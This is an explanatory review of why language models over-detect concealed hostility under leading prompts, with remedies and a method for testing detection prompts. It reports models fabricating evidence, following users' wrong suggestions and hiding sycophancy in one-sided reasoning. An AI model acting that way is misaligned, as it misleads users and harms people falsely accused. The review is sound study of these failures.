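People rarely ask a model to look for concealed hostility in messages they consider friendly. A model could therefore reasonably treat the instruction as a sign that hostility is more common than usual in these messages, and it should then need less evidence before reporting it. Requiring less evidence is a mistake if the user's suspicion is baseless or if the model gives that suspicion too much weight.

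Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how much weight models give to a stated base rate. Six open models were told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written, then judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock compared each model before post-training (the base model) with its final version.

If a text gives no clue either way, the odds that it is AI-written are 1 to 4 when 20% of the texts are AI-written and 4 to 1 when 80% are. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should therefore multiply the odds by 16, for this text and every other.

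The base models changed the odds too little, multiplying them by 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models changed them too much, multiplying them by about 40 to more than 50,000. On the logarithmic scale Laubrock used, the base models' changes were 6% to 51% of the correct size, and those of the five post-trained models were 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct size. The sixth post-trained model, a reasoning version of OLMo 3, changed the odds about as little as its base model did.

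Telling the models that a higher share of the texts was AI-written mainly shifted their criterion, making them readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell AI texts from others, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A model that treated a warning about hostility in the same way would report more hostility without getting better at recognising it.

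The size of the overreaction is less certain. When the sentence gave the share of human texts first, the factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from about 42,000 to about 270. Post-trained models also tend to give more extreme probabilities for everything. Relative to their response to the texts themselves, most of them still gave the base rate more weight than the base models did, but by a much smaller margin. All the models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

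The instruction "Identify the concealed hostility" states no percentage, so these results don't apply to it directly. Base rates alone also don't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts on hotel reviews. The model gave more false alarms when told only that reviews "might be deceptive or truthful" than when told that half were deceptive.

Laubrock also found that post-training reduced the models' average sensitivity to authorship. The developers of two models had released versions from each stage of training. On summaries of textbook chapters, the reduction in these models came when they learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Post-training can therefore distort a model's judgement without rewarding agreement. It can also improve a model's judgement, since it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true.

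### Reasons that fit the verdict

A model that has to explain a detection may look only for evidence that supports it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had endorsed a false claim. In 43% of cases, the models had selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, they had fabricated evidence, almost always after the user had asked for a piece of writing that supported the claim. Telling a model to quote the hostile passage in a text that has none could have a similar effect.

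In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models more or less likely to follow a user's suggestion. Six models answered questions with and without a remark that suggested a wrong answer, using wording such as "I think the answer might be". The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested answer on factual and mathematical questions. The first figure in each cell is for immediate answers, and the second is for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

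| Model | Original answer was right | Original answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% / 17.2% | 25.2% / 45.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% / 23.9% | 61.4% / 26.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% / 1.3% | 13.4% / 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% / 14.5% | 43.1% / 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% / 25.1% | 72.6% / 34.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% / 8.2% | 53.8% / 20.0% |

Reasoning made five of the models less likely to follow the suggestion, but it made Claude more likely to. Reasoning did not appear to help in the hotel-review experiment, where the user's disagreement moved reasoning models 11.3 points towards "genuine" and the other models 11.0 points.

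The models in the table followed suggestions more often when their original answer was wrong. This fits suggestibility, if a wrong answer is a sign of uncertainty. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis of preference training, in which uncertain models shift most. The pattern therefore doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

Reasoning could hide sycophancy when it did not prevent it. Feng and colleagues examined the reasoning of three open models when they gave the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, before jumping to the suggested one. On questions of opinion, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested choice. A reader could notice a contradiction, but a one-sided argument may seem reasonable. The models also followed suggestions more often on questions of opinion, and whether an ambiguous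 email is hostile is closer to that kind of question.

Feng and colleagues also used the models' internal activations to estimate which answer they favoured at each point in their reasoning. Some models first favoured their original answer, then moved towards the user's as they reasoned. This suggests that the reasoning can help produce a verdict as well as justify one already reached.

Justifying a verdict is a better explanation for fabricated evidence than for false alarms in general. It cannot explain every false alarm, because in the code reviews GPT-4o gave its verdict before its explanation.

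### How far the comparison with the children holds

Leading wording can mislead both children and models. When the questioner assumed there was a cabinet in the room, the preschoolers reported one, although there was none. Llama-3-8B likewise reported angry voters that its questioner had assumed.

The questioner's expectation also matters in both cases. The social worker who had read a false account of a game got false reports from children without meaning to mislead them. A user can likewise pass on a suspicion to a model while sincerely asking for an accurate reading.

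The rewards given to the children and to models are only partly comparable. The McMartin interviewers praised children for particular accusations during the interview, while a model's rewards came earlier, during training, from people who knew nothing about the present user. The model is more like a child who has learned at school that adults usually ask questions with a particular answer in mind.

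The largest difference is that the children had to remember a past event, while a model judging an email is given the email with the question. The model and anyone checking its answer can compare "finally" with the rest of the message. Having the text available makes false alarms easier to catch, but the results from Kim and colleagues show that it does not prevent them.

The children whom interviewers had rewarded for accusations repeated them in a later, neutral interview. By contrast, a leading prompt does not change a model's parameters, so a new conversation normally starts without the earlier suggestion. Within one conversation, however, the suggestion and the model's first answer remain in the model's input, and some products also carry information from one conversation to the next.

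### Witness, investigator or interviewer

A model that judges a text is in the position of an investigator rather than an interviewed child, because it has no experience of an event to remember. The closest human evidence is therefore the research on police, who called statements deceptive more readily than other people did but were no better at recognising lies. Strict prompts had much the same effect on models that judged research proposals. The students who learned the supposed signs of lying gave more reasons for their judgements but were less accurate, which also makes them a good comparison for a model given a list of hostile cues.

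The comparison with a witness fits when the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Someone who asks the model why a public figure insulted a colleague, when no insult took place, is questioning it much as an interviewer questions a child. The experiments on political presuppositions and on suggestibility are examples of this. The comparison also fits when a user keeps rejecting the model's answer, even if the text is available, because the user is applying pressure similar to that of an interviewer who repeats a question until the child says yes.

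A model can also be the interviewer. Suppose a company uses a model to interview employees about a manager and tells it beforehand that the manager is a bully. The model might then ask leading questions, like the social worker with the false account. This would repeat the original problem most directly, because the employees' memories can change even if the model's cannot.

A model told to "Identify the concealed hostility" is best compared to an investigator whose superior has already announced the conclusion. The research on children explains how the wording conveys that conclusion, but the research on investigators is a better guide to what happens when someone applies that conclusion to evidence they can see.

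### Obedience or belief

When a model raises a false alarm, the instruction may have changed how it interpreted the message, which is closer to a false belief, or the model may only have supplied what the user asked for, which is closer to obedience. "Belief" here means only that the model would give the same answer without the leading instruction.

The Sam Stone study found a similar difference in children. Many accused Stone of a misdeed but did not maintain that they had seen it when gently challenged.

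Some models also seem to be obeying the prompt. Chang describes a recurring pattern in which a model's reasoning contradicts the user's hint but its final answer follows it. In ErrorBench, several models reported exactly the number of errors the prompt had stated, but their corrections improved very little. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then described it as correct.

Laubrock's study shows that a model can answer much less accurately than its internal information would allow. Linear probes, which Wu and Shi also used to look for malice, separated human from AI-written textbook summaries very well, with a typical d' of 3.7. The post-trained models' own answers had a d' between about −0.5 and 0.7. Laubrock did not test leading instructions, so the study shows only that such a gap can exist.

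Both explanations can apply to the same answer. The models that Feng and colleagues examined sometimes moved towards the user's suggestion while reasoning. A model could start by complying and end up favouring the suggested answer internally.

If a model raises a false alarm only because it is following its instructions, asking it neutrally in a new conversation should often make the false alarm disappear. If the model really interprets the message as hostile, it will make the same mistake when asked neutrally, so a consistent answer is not proof of a correct one. Only information from outside the model, such as the writer's explanation, can correct that mistake.

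Because models obey instructions, a more capable model is not automatically safer. It may be better at noticing that a message is harmless, but also at making a hostile reading sound convincing when told to find one. GPT-5.4 judged research proposals comparatively well until the strict prompt made it call every one weak.

When someone tells a model to find hostile messages, the number it finds depends partly on the instruction. If a manager runs "Identify the concealed hostility" on a year of a colleague's emails and gets 200 findings, the number may reflect the manager's suspicion more than the colleague's behavior. Each finding may still come with an accurate quotation and a plausible explanation, and the colleague would have to answer all 200.

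## Which instructions reduce false detections, and what do they cost?

A manager who gets 200 findings from "Identify the concealed hostility" could reword the instruction, change the order in which the model works, or check each finding by other means. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on computer code, hate speech or questions of opinion, but apparently none on concealed hostility in ordinary messages. The remedies below are ordered roughly from the best tested to the least. A remedy can reduce false alarms just by making a model less likely to report anything, so its effect on missed cases matters too.

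### Reasons before the verdict

The most careful test comes from chip design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of short circuit designs written in Verilog. Each pair had one correct and one faulty design for the same specification. A model saw one design at a time and had to call it correct or buggy, then give a short reason. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they called buggy ranged from 2% to 59%.

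Mahmud then told the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step and give the reason before the verdict. Three models that normally give short answers became 11 to 16 points more accurate. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%. It had missed only 2 faulty designs before, so nearly all of its gain came from fewer false alarms. Its false alarm rate must have fallen from 59% to under 30%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

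Putting the reason before the verdict mattered more than adding the tracing instruction. On the same three models, it raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without the tracing instruction. Adding the tracing instruction but leaving the verdict first tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Once a model had written its verdict, its reasoning rarely changed it. In 15 answers, the explanation contradicted the verdict, as when Google's Gemma 4 called a design correct and then explained why it was buggy. The models got all 15 of these cases right when they gave the reason first.

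This may not carry over to detecting hostility. Step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's false alarms on the film dialogues, perhaps because inferences about someone's motives, unlike steps in analyzing a circuit, are not clearly right or wrong, so they can add suspicion that nothing corrects. The effect probably depends on what the model is told to think about as well as when it is told to think.

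Jin and Chen tried two prompts that direct the model's attention in this way. One told the model to list what a program must do, check the code against each item, then decide. The other told it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. Jin and Chen removed the request for a fix from both prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, in that order.

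| Model | Verdict only | List requirements, then check | Describe the code, then compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 / 36.3 / 37.5 | 28.0 / 51.7 / 30.0 | 14.6 / 31.1 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 33.5 / 27.5 | 32.3 / 30.9 / 17.5 | 26.2 / 37.5 / 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 43.1 / 20.0 | 17.1 / 33.9 / 22.5 | 22.0 / 37.3 / 17.5 |

Each prompt reduced false alarms in seven of the nine comparisons with the plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4o gained most from describing the code first. But this experiment used only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how many bugs models would miss with these prompts.

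Having the model describe a text before judging it resembles the NICHD protocol, in which the interviewer asks for an open-ended account before asking any specific questions. With an email, the model would state what the message says before considering whether it is hostile.

### Running the proposed fix

In their later study, Jin and Chen kept the prompt that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, and added a filter that tests the fix. When a model rejects a program, the filter runs the original and the model's corrected version on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

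The filter changes the verdict to "correct" if both versions pass and behave the same, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix breaks it. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter keeps the rejection. If both fail, it falls back on the collection's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

The table averages the published rates for five models.

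| Collection | False alarms, before / after | Misses, before / after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 54.8% / 16.3% | 3.7% / 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% / 28.9% | 4.4% / 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% / 24.0% | 14.5% / 16.5% |

No change of wording has reduced false alarms by an amount comparable to the filter with so few extra misses. But this comparison overstates the filter's advantage, because the filter uses the tests that come with each collection, which correct programs pass by design. A developer who already had such good tests could run them without asking a model. Misses rose most on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

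The closest thing to such a test for a claim of hostility is evidence from outside the model, such as the finance department's record of the fault that delayed the budget file.

### Saying what counts and what does not

Melis and colleagues tested definitions on hate speech, which is closer to concealed hostility than code is. They compared prompts that included a definition with a prompt that had none. These are Mistral-7B's errors on harmless posts that resemble hate speech and on a group of difficult hateful posts.

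| Prompt | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No definition | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Definition that mentions implicit hate | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Definition with exceptions | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Definition with both | 26.0% | 21.8% |

The exceptions, which exclude attacks on someone's character, ideas or opinions, cut false alarms by more than 11 points. With them, however, the model missed more real hate than it did with no definition. Among hateful posts with disguised spellings, misses rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The definition that mentioned implicit hate and had no exceptions reduced both false alarms and misses.

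Telling a model that "bluntness does not count as hostility" would probably also make it miss some real hostility, since some hostile people are careful to sound merely blunt. Adding a definition doesn't help every model, and Llama-3 produced more false alarms when given one.

Examples can help more than a definition if they resemble the text being judged. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, built a system that searches labelled tweets for eight that share words with a new tweet or mention the same group of people. It adds them to the prompt, each labelled "hate" or "not hate".

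Without examples, the small model Qwen2.5-7B flagged 34.0% of the harmless tweets and missed 24.0% of the hateful ones. Eight randomly chosen examples hardly helped. With the selected examples, it flagged 22.6% and missed 22.3%. By these rates, its d' rose from 1.12 to 1.51, so it got better at telling the two kinds of tweet apart and did not just flag fewer tweets.

Part of that gain may come from the model learning how one group of labellers uses the word "hate", because the examples and the test tweets came from the same dataset, Latent Hatred, some of whose labels are doubtful. The result also comes from only one model. An office that wanted the same benefit would need a set of its own messages, with labels that its staff agreed on.

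### A question instead of an assertion

The most obvious fix is to replace "Identify the concealed hostility" with "Is there any hostility here?" Interviewers of children made the same change when they stopped asking questions that assumed the misdeed had happened. The best evidence on language models is about sycophancy rather than detection.

For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They rewrote each question as statements, beliefs and firm convictions, and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models then scored the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to the assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on these faults than answers to the questions, and the scores rose with the certainty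 the user expressed.

They then tried three remedies on the assertions. The figures are estimates from their statistical model, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Remedy | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turns the assertion into a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| Another model writes the question, and the answering model responds to that | −0.55 |

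Dubois and colleagues found that rewriting a request as a question reduced the model's agreement with the user more than telling the model to be less agreeable did. The reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewriting. Part of the reduction comes from how agreement was measured, since a question contains no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no right answers, so they could not tell whether the less agreeable replies were more accurate.

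In Yang's proofreading test, which had right answers, asking a neutral question made little difference compared with claiming that the text contained errors. The neutral version still encouraged the model to find errors, because every version of the prompt included a standing instruction that called the model a "grammar error detection assistant" and told it to list every error it found. Rewording the user's question may achieve little if the system prompt still gives the model a detection role.

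Stating a number of errors did much more harm, and Yang recommends leaving expected numbers out. Prompt templates can include them. In a 2024 competition on finding mistakes in clinical notes, the organisers told GPT-4 in their prompt that each note had at most one error. A request to "list the five most hostile phrases" also sets a quota. However, removing the number can make the list longer, as it did for GPT-5.4.

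A developer could instead try to train deference out of a model, but this is risky. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's belief, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. The study concludes that sycophancy and ordinary learning from a prompt are closely connected, so suppressing one could make a model less responsive to context in general. Such a model might also ignore the manager's explanation that the finance system was down. Rewording the question removes the user's guess without removing the facts.

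### Permission to find nothing

A model should be allowed to call a message harmless or to say that it cannot tell. These are different permissions, and the evidence for each is different.

In Zhou's study of ironic Chinese posts, adding "benign" to the possible answers cut false alarms by about 23 points. No other wording change has had as large an effect on a task so closely related to detecting hostility. Some of the drop occurred because a model that can choose only harmful labels has little chance of classifying a harmless post correctly. Even with the "benign" option, the models flagged most of the neutral posts.

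Telling models they may abstain has helped less. Every prompt Mahmud used for judging a single design said that the model could abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The published error rates imply at most one abstention in the 2,736 judgements made with the standard prompt. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 67 correct designs and abstained on none. The option therefore did not prevent false alarms, but the study can't show how many there would have been without it, because it never tested a single-design prompt that left it out.

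Models may abstain more readily on an ambiguous email than on a circuit, which is either correct or not. They may also need more than permission to abstain. Interviewers who follow the NICHD protocol have the child practise saying "I don't know". A prompt could similarly include an example message for which "cannot tell" is the right answer, but nobody appears to have tested this for detecting hostility. It would probably also make models too cautious, as Saywitz and Moan-Hardie saw in children after similar training.

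### A second reader told to refute

Another approach is to have one model propose findings and others try to refute them. In Agarwal's search for security flaws, some agents argued that a proposed flaw was real while others tried to refute it. At the first stage, the refuters saw only the claim, so that a persuasive argument for it could not sway them.

In the two projects that used the finished procedure, this review rejected 25 of 30 proposed flaws. That count doesn't show whether the review could tell real flaws from false ones, because a refuter that rejected everything would have removed all 30. Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected flaws were real, but he knows of one, the flaw in the image-colour library. The agents had dismissed it because they believed that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes, but 4.8 kilobytes was enough.

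"Refute this finding" presupposes that the finding is wrong, just as "identify the hostility" presupposes that it is right. It could therefore lead the model to explain away a real insult, much as the interviewers excused the janitor. This risk is a reason to have one model argue each side and to show the original message to whoever decides.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, as with the false flaw in OpenSSL. In another of Agarwal's projects, three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order, which an agent starting afresh then corrected. He cites research in which models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time. Mahmud found a similar problem when one model answered the same question five times. The answers were identical in 93% to 94% of cases, and taking the majority never improved accuracy. A vote among three models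 from different developers matched the best single model, at 97.4%.

A different model is a better second reviewer than another copy of the first, though the two can still make the same mistake. In Agarwal's work on a file-system library, a reviewer model from another developer found faults in 3 of 19 repairs that the first developer's models had approved.

### The innocent reading and the exact words

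In O'Brien's experiment, people who had to explain why their suspect might be the wrong one became less biased. The corresponding instruction for a model is to give the strongest innocent reading of a message as well as the hostile one. No study has measured its effect on false alarms about hostility.

The nearest test concerns social stereotypes. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had eight small models answer a question, consider the same question framed from the opposite side (for example, "women are more emotional than men" instead of "men are more rational than women"), write guidelines for a fair answer, and then revise their answer. The procedure reduced the models' bias score by 93% on average on a set of questions about people from different groups, where the text did not contain the answer. The correct answer was always "unknown", so a model that had only become more likely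 to answer "unknown" would have scored equally well.

Almost any message can be read innocently, and people who conceal hostility depend on that. A model instructed to clear a message whenever it can think of an innocent reading will miss most of what it was meant to find. The prompt should instead have the model judge which reading the message and the known circumstances support better. Asking about each reading in a separate conversation, as in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's distractor method, might also stop the first reading from influencing how the model judges the others.

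Requiring an exact quotation has the more modest aim of letting the manager or a short program catch invented wording. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that a model checking code cite the requirement the program breaks, give an input that makes the program fail, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. They did not test whether this reduces false alarms.

An accurate quotation can still prove nothing, as with "finally". Kim and Lee treat an explanation that relies on a quoted phrase of one to three words as a sign that the model has taken a shortcut. Asking the model to quote the whole sentence may therefore be safer.

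Someone still has to judge whether the quoted words support the finding. Mahmud had two models audit the reasons given for correct detections. A third model settled disagreements, and a human checked the reasons marked false. Of all the reasons audited, 94% identified the real fault. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

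### What developers tell models about intent

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, appeared in May 2024 and had a rule headed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer". The February 2025 revision kept a section called "Assume best intentions".

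These passages concern the person who gives the model a task and do not cover how charitably the model should read an email by somebody else. If a manager asks the model to find concealed hostility in such an email, assuming the best of the manager might even mean taking the manager's suspicion more seriously.

An organisation can write a standing instruction about the people whose messages are being judged, such as "Assume good faith unless the text gives specific evidence against it". Nobody seems to have tested one on harmless messages. If it worked like Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts, it would mainly raise the model's threshold for flagging a message, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. It might have no effect on some models, such as the two Gemma models that checked mathematics.

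### Rewriting the prompt

These findings can be applied one at a time to the instruction "Identify the concealed hostility".

The first change is to ask "Is there any hostility in this message?", which removes both the presupposition and the word "concealed".

The question still makes the model start by searching for a hidden meaning. Asking it to first state what the recipient would learn from the message gives it an ordinary description to work from.

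The prompt should next define what the model is looking for. "Hostility" could mean anything from a threat to a missing "please", so the definition should specify what counts, including indirect hostility, and list a few things that do not count on their own.

The person writing the prompt should then add the relevant circumstances. In the experiment on restaurant recommendations, labelling each review with its restaurant cut the overseers' false alarms and probably improved their judgement. The manager's reader needs to know that the finance system was down. The added context should be facts rather than opinions about the writer's character, because a character sketch would have the same effect as the stories about clumsy Sam Stone.

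The last changes set out the answer. If any wording might be hostile, the model copies the sentence exactly and gives both a hostile and an innocent reading. It gives its verdict at the end, and "not hostile" and "cannot tell" are among the options. The result reads:

> Here is a message and what is known about the circumstances. First say briefly what the writer is telling the recipient. Then consider whether any wording is hostile, meaning that it insults, belittles or threatens the recipient, openly or indirectly. Impatience, bluntness and a missing greeting are not enough on their own. If a sentence might be hostile, copy it exactly, give the strongest hostile and innocent readings, and say which one the message and the circumstances support better. Finish with "hostile", "not hostile" or "cannot tell".

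Given only "Thanks for finally sending this", a model might answer that "finally" could express either annoyance or relief, and finish with "cannot tell". Told about the fault in the finance system, it might finish with "not hostile". (Both answers are invented.)

The table shows what each change rests on.

| Change | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Question instead of assertion | Tests of sycophancy; little effect in proofreading |
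| Description first | Tests on correct code, with no count of misses |
| Definition with exclusions | Tests on hate speech; more misses for one model |
| Known circumstances | A test with labelled restaurant reviews |
| Reasons before the verdict | Tests on circuit designs |
| "Not hostile" as an option | A test on ironic posts |
| "Cannot tell" as an option | Analogy with child interviews; models rarely abstained on circuits |
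| Innocent reading | Analogy with O'Brien's experiment and tests of social bias |
| Exact quotation | No test of false alarms, but easy to check |

No study has tested the whole prompt, and its parts could work against each other. It requires much more writing than a plain question does, and GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it had to explain its verdicts. Those explanations came after the verdicts, but the effect was large enough that the extra writing in this prompt might also increase false detections. A plain question such as "Is there any hostility in this message?" may work better for some models.

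### When more false alarms are worth it

Most of these remedies can also reduce correct detections, and whether that matters depends on how the model's reports are used. For content moderation, Melis and colleagues recommend a model that misses little for platforms that want to keep out all hateful posts, and a model with few false alarms for platforms that worry about removing harmless ones. Jin and Chen make a similar point about code. A team that writes aircraft software might accept GPT-4o's 77 extra rejections of correct programs to catch 4 more bugs, while most other teams would stop using the reviewer.

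The choice can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability that a message is hostile, M the harm done by missing a hostile message and F the harm done by flagging a harmless one. Flagging does less expected harm than staying silent when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, the chance should be above 90%.

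The share of messages that are hostile also matters. The two imaginary judges had the same d', but the ready one caught 45 more of every 100 hostile messages than the cautious one and flagged 45 more of every 100 harmless ones. In 1,000 messages, the ready judge's extra reports would divide into correct and false detections as follows.

| Hostile messages in 1,000 | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra hit |
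| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 225 | 225 | 1 |
| 100 | 45 | 405 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 445.5 | 99 |

The last row is probably closest to the truth for an ordinary office, and there the ready judge is the better choice only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could be that much worse when the model is looking for threats of violence and a trained person reads every report before anyone acts. The ready judge could also be the better choice when someone who is already being harassed asks for help with a folder of messages, because hostility is common in such a folder and the person wants to know about the doubtful cases. Ma and colleagues accepted extra false alarms about manipulation for a similar reason.

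When a manager searches a colleague's emails for grounds to complain, the manager chooses the prompt, but false alarms harm the colleague. A manager who counts only the hostile messages found will prefer a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

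## How can a detection prompt be tested before anyone relies on it?

Suppose an office archive holds 10,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. With one detection prompt, a model catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 hostile messages and 990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. With a stricter prompt, the model catches 70% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 70 hostile messages and 198 harmless ones, so its precision is about 26%.

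The stricter prompt does not improve the model's judgement, since d' is about 2.6 with both prompts. It only raises the criterion (c) from 0 to 0.76, which costs 20 hits and avoids 792 false alarms. To choose between the prompts, a manager needs both rates and a rough idea of how common hostility is. If b is the base rate, then

precision = (H × b) / (H × b + FA × (1 − b))

### Precision when the hidden thing is rare

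In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) applied this formula to measured error rates. They studied hidden intentions in chatbot answers, such as promoting a brand or making the user feel guilty. They set up two small models to answer with a hidden intention on some topics and without one on others, in equal numbers. Other models then judged the answers. One prompt described the intention to look for, and a generic one asked only whether the answer had any hidden intention.

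The hit and false alarm rates in the table are averages over ten kinds of intention. The last three columns give the resulting precision at three base rates.

| Model and prompt | Hits | False alarms | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, intention described | 82% | 11% | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, generic | 73% | 10% | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, intention described | 93% | 15% | 86% | 41% | 6% |
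| Claude Opus 4, generic | 98% | 66% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| o3, intention described | 78% | 10% | 89% | 46% | 7% |
| o3, generic | 48% | 3% | 94% | 64% | 14% |

With the generic prompt, Claude Opus 4 missed almost no hidden intentions, but if 1% of cases contained one, it would raise about 67 false alarms for every hit. With the same prompt and at the same rate, o3 would have the best precision, but it missed half of the hidden intentions.

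Describing the intention in the prompt cut Opus's average false alarm rate from 66% to 15%, so a specific detection prompt can be safer than a vague one. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generic prompt's false alarms may have been correct detections of a different intention. False alarm rates also varied widely between intentions. With the intention described, GPT-5.4 flagged none of the clean answers when it looked for invented consensus but 55% when it looked for unsafe code.

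The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when hidden intentions are rare. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets from a single day, each labelled by three people. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. They scored the detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across all the thresholds a detector could use. The mean score was 87.2% on purpose-written test cases, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

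Much of that drop occurs because average precision falls with the base rate, even if a detector's judgement does not change. Most of the detectors were trained classifiers, and the two language models were small. The errors are still a useful guide to what a test should include. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country scored as most hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful.

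### Choosing and altering the texts

The tester should start with clean texts that resemble the messages the prompt will be used on. For an office, these would include thanks, reminders, corrections and refusals. Many should be blunt but friendly, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms, as the offensive tweets were.

Several people should read each text and keep it only if they agree that it is harmless. They need an option for doubt, such as "Hard to say" in the toxicity question that Yue used, so that the tester can set doubtful texts aside.

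A fair test needs labels from people who have not seen the model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people label the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19. GPT-4 had an F1 score of .47 against labels from people who worked unaided, and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the higher score came entirely from people adopting its suggestions.

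The tester then pairs each clean text with a version altered to contain hostility. For example:

- Clean: "Thanks for finally sending this. I'll tell the others that it has arrived."
- Hostile: "Thanks for finally sending this. I'll tell the others that you can manage it after all."

The two versions should be about the same length and differ only in the part that makes one of them hostile. If a model flags both, it is probably reacting to "finally" or to something else both versions share. The pairs should also vary in difficulty, because a test with only open insults would barely measure how well the prompt detects concealed hostility.

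Readers should also check the altered texts, because an attempt to add something hidden can fail. Three people checked a sample of the answers that Srivastav and colleagues generated, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of intention.

### Running the prompts and marking the answers

The model should judge each text with both the detection prompt and a neutral prompt, such as "Say briefly what the writer is telling the recipient," in a new conversation each time. The tester can then compare the answers to see what the detection prompt adds.

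The tester should keep everything else the same, including the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cacioli found that changing the temperature moved both the criterion and the measured sensitivity. The tester should also mix the prompts within each batch, so that a change in the company's service is not mistaken for an effect of wording. Yue did this by rerunning the main prompt alongside a later variant.

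One run per text is not enough. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models sometimes failed on repeated runs of the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0, and that a few runs underestimated the failure rate. Repeated runs show how stable a verdict is, but they do not replace testing on additional texts.

A neutral prompt produces a description instead of a yes or no, so people have to decide whether each answer reports hostility. They should not know which prompt produced each answer, or they may read more suspicion into the answers to the detection prompt. Some answers will repeat words from the prompt, so the tester should remove those words before anyone judges the answers.

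### Working out the results

The tester can now calculate the hit rate, the false alarm rate, d' and c for each prompt. The formulas for d' and c fail if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the hit and false alarm counts, and 1 to each of the hostile and clean text counts, before calculating the rates.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Xiaoshan Zhou, 2026) applied this correction to the results of a model that judged photographs of earthquake damage. The model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. The corrected rates are 10.5/38 and 0.5/29, which give a d' of 1.52 and a criterion (c) of 1.35. Altering the model's internal activations in a direction associated with fear raised the hits to 28 of 37. The criterion fell by 1.52 and d' fell by 0.49, so the model became more likely to call a building unsafe but no better at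 telling unsafe buildings from the others.

Zhou treats a change as a pure shift in criterion if c moves by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. The 0.10 limit on d' is too tight for 65 buildings, because chance alone can move d' much further. A tester should report a margin of error for both c and d'.

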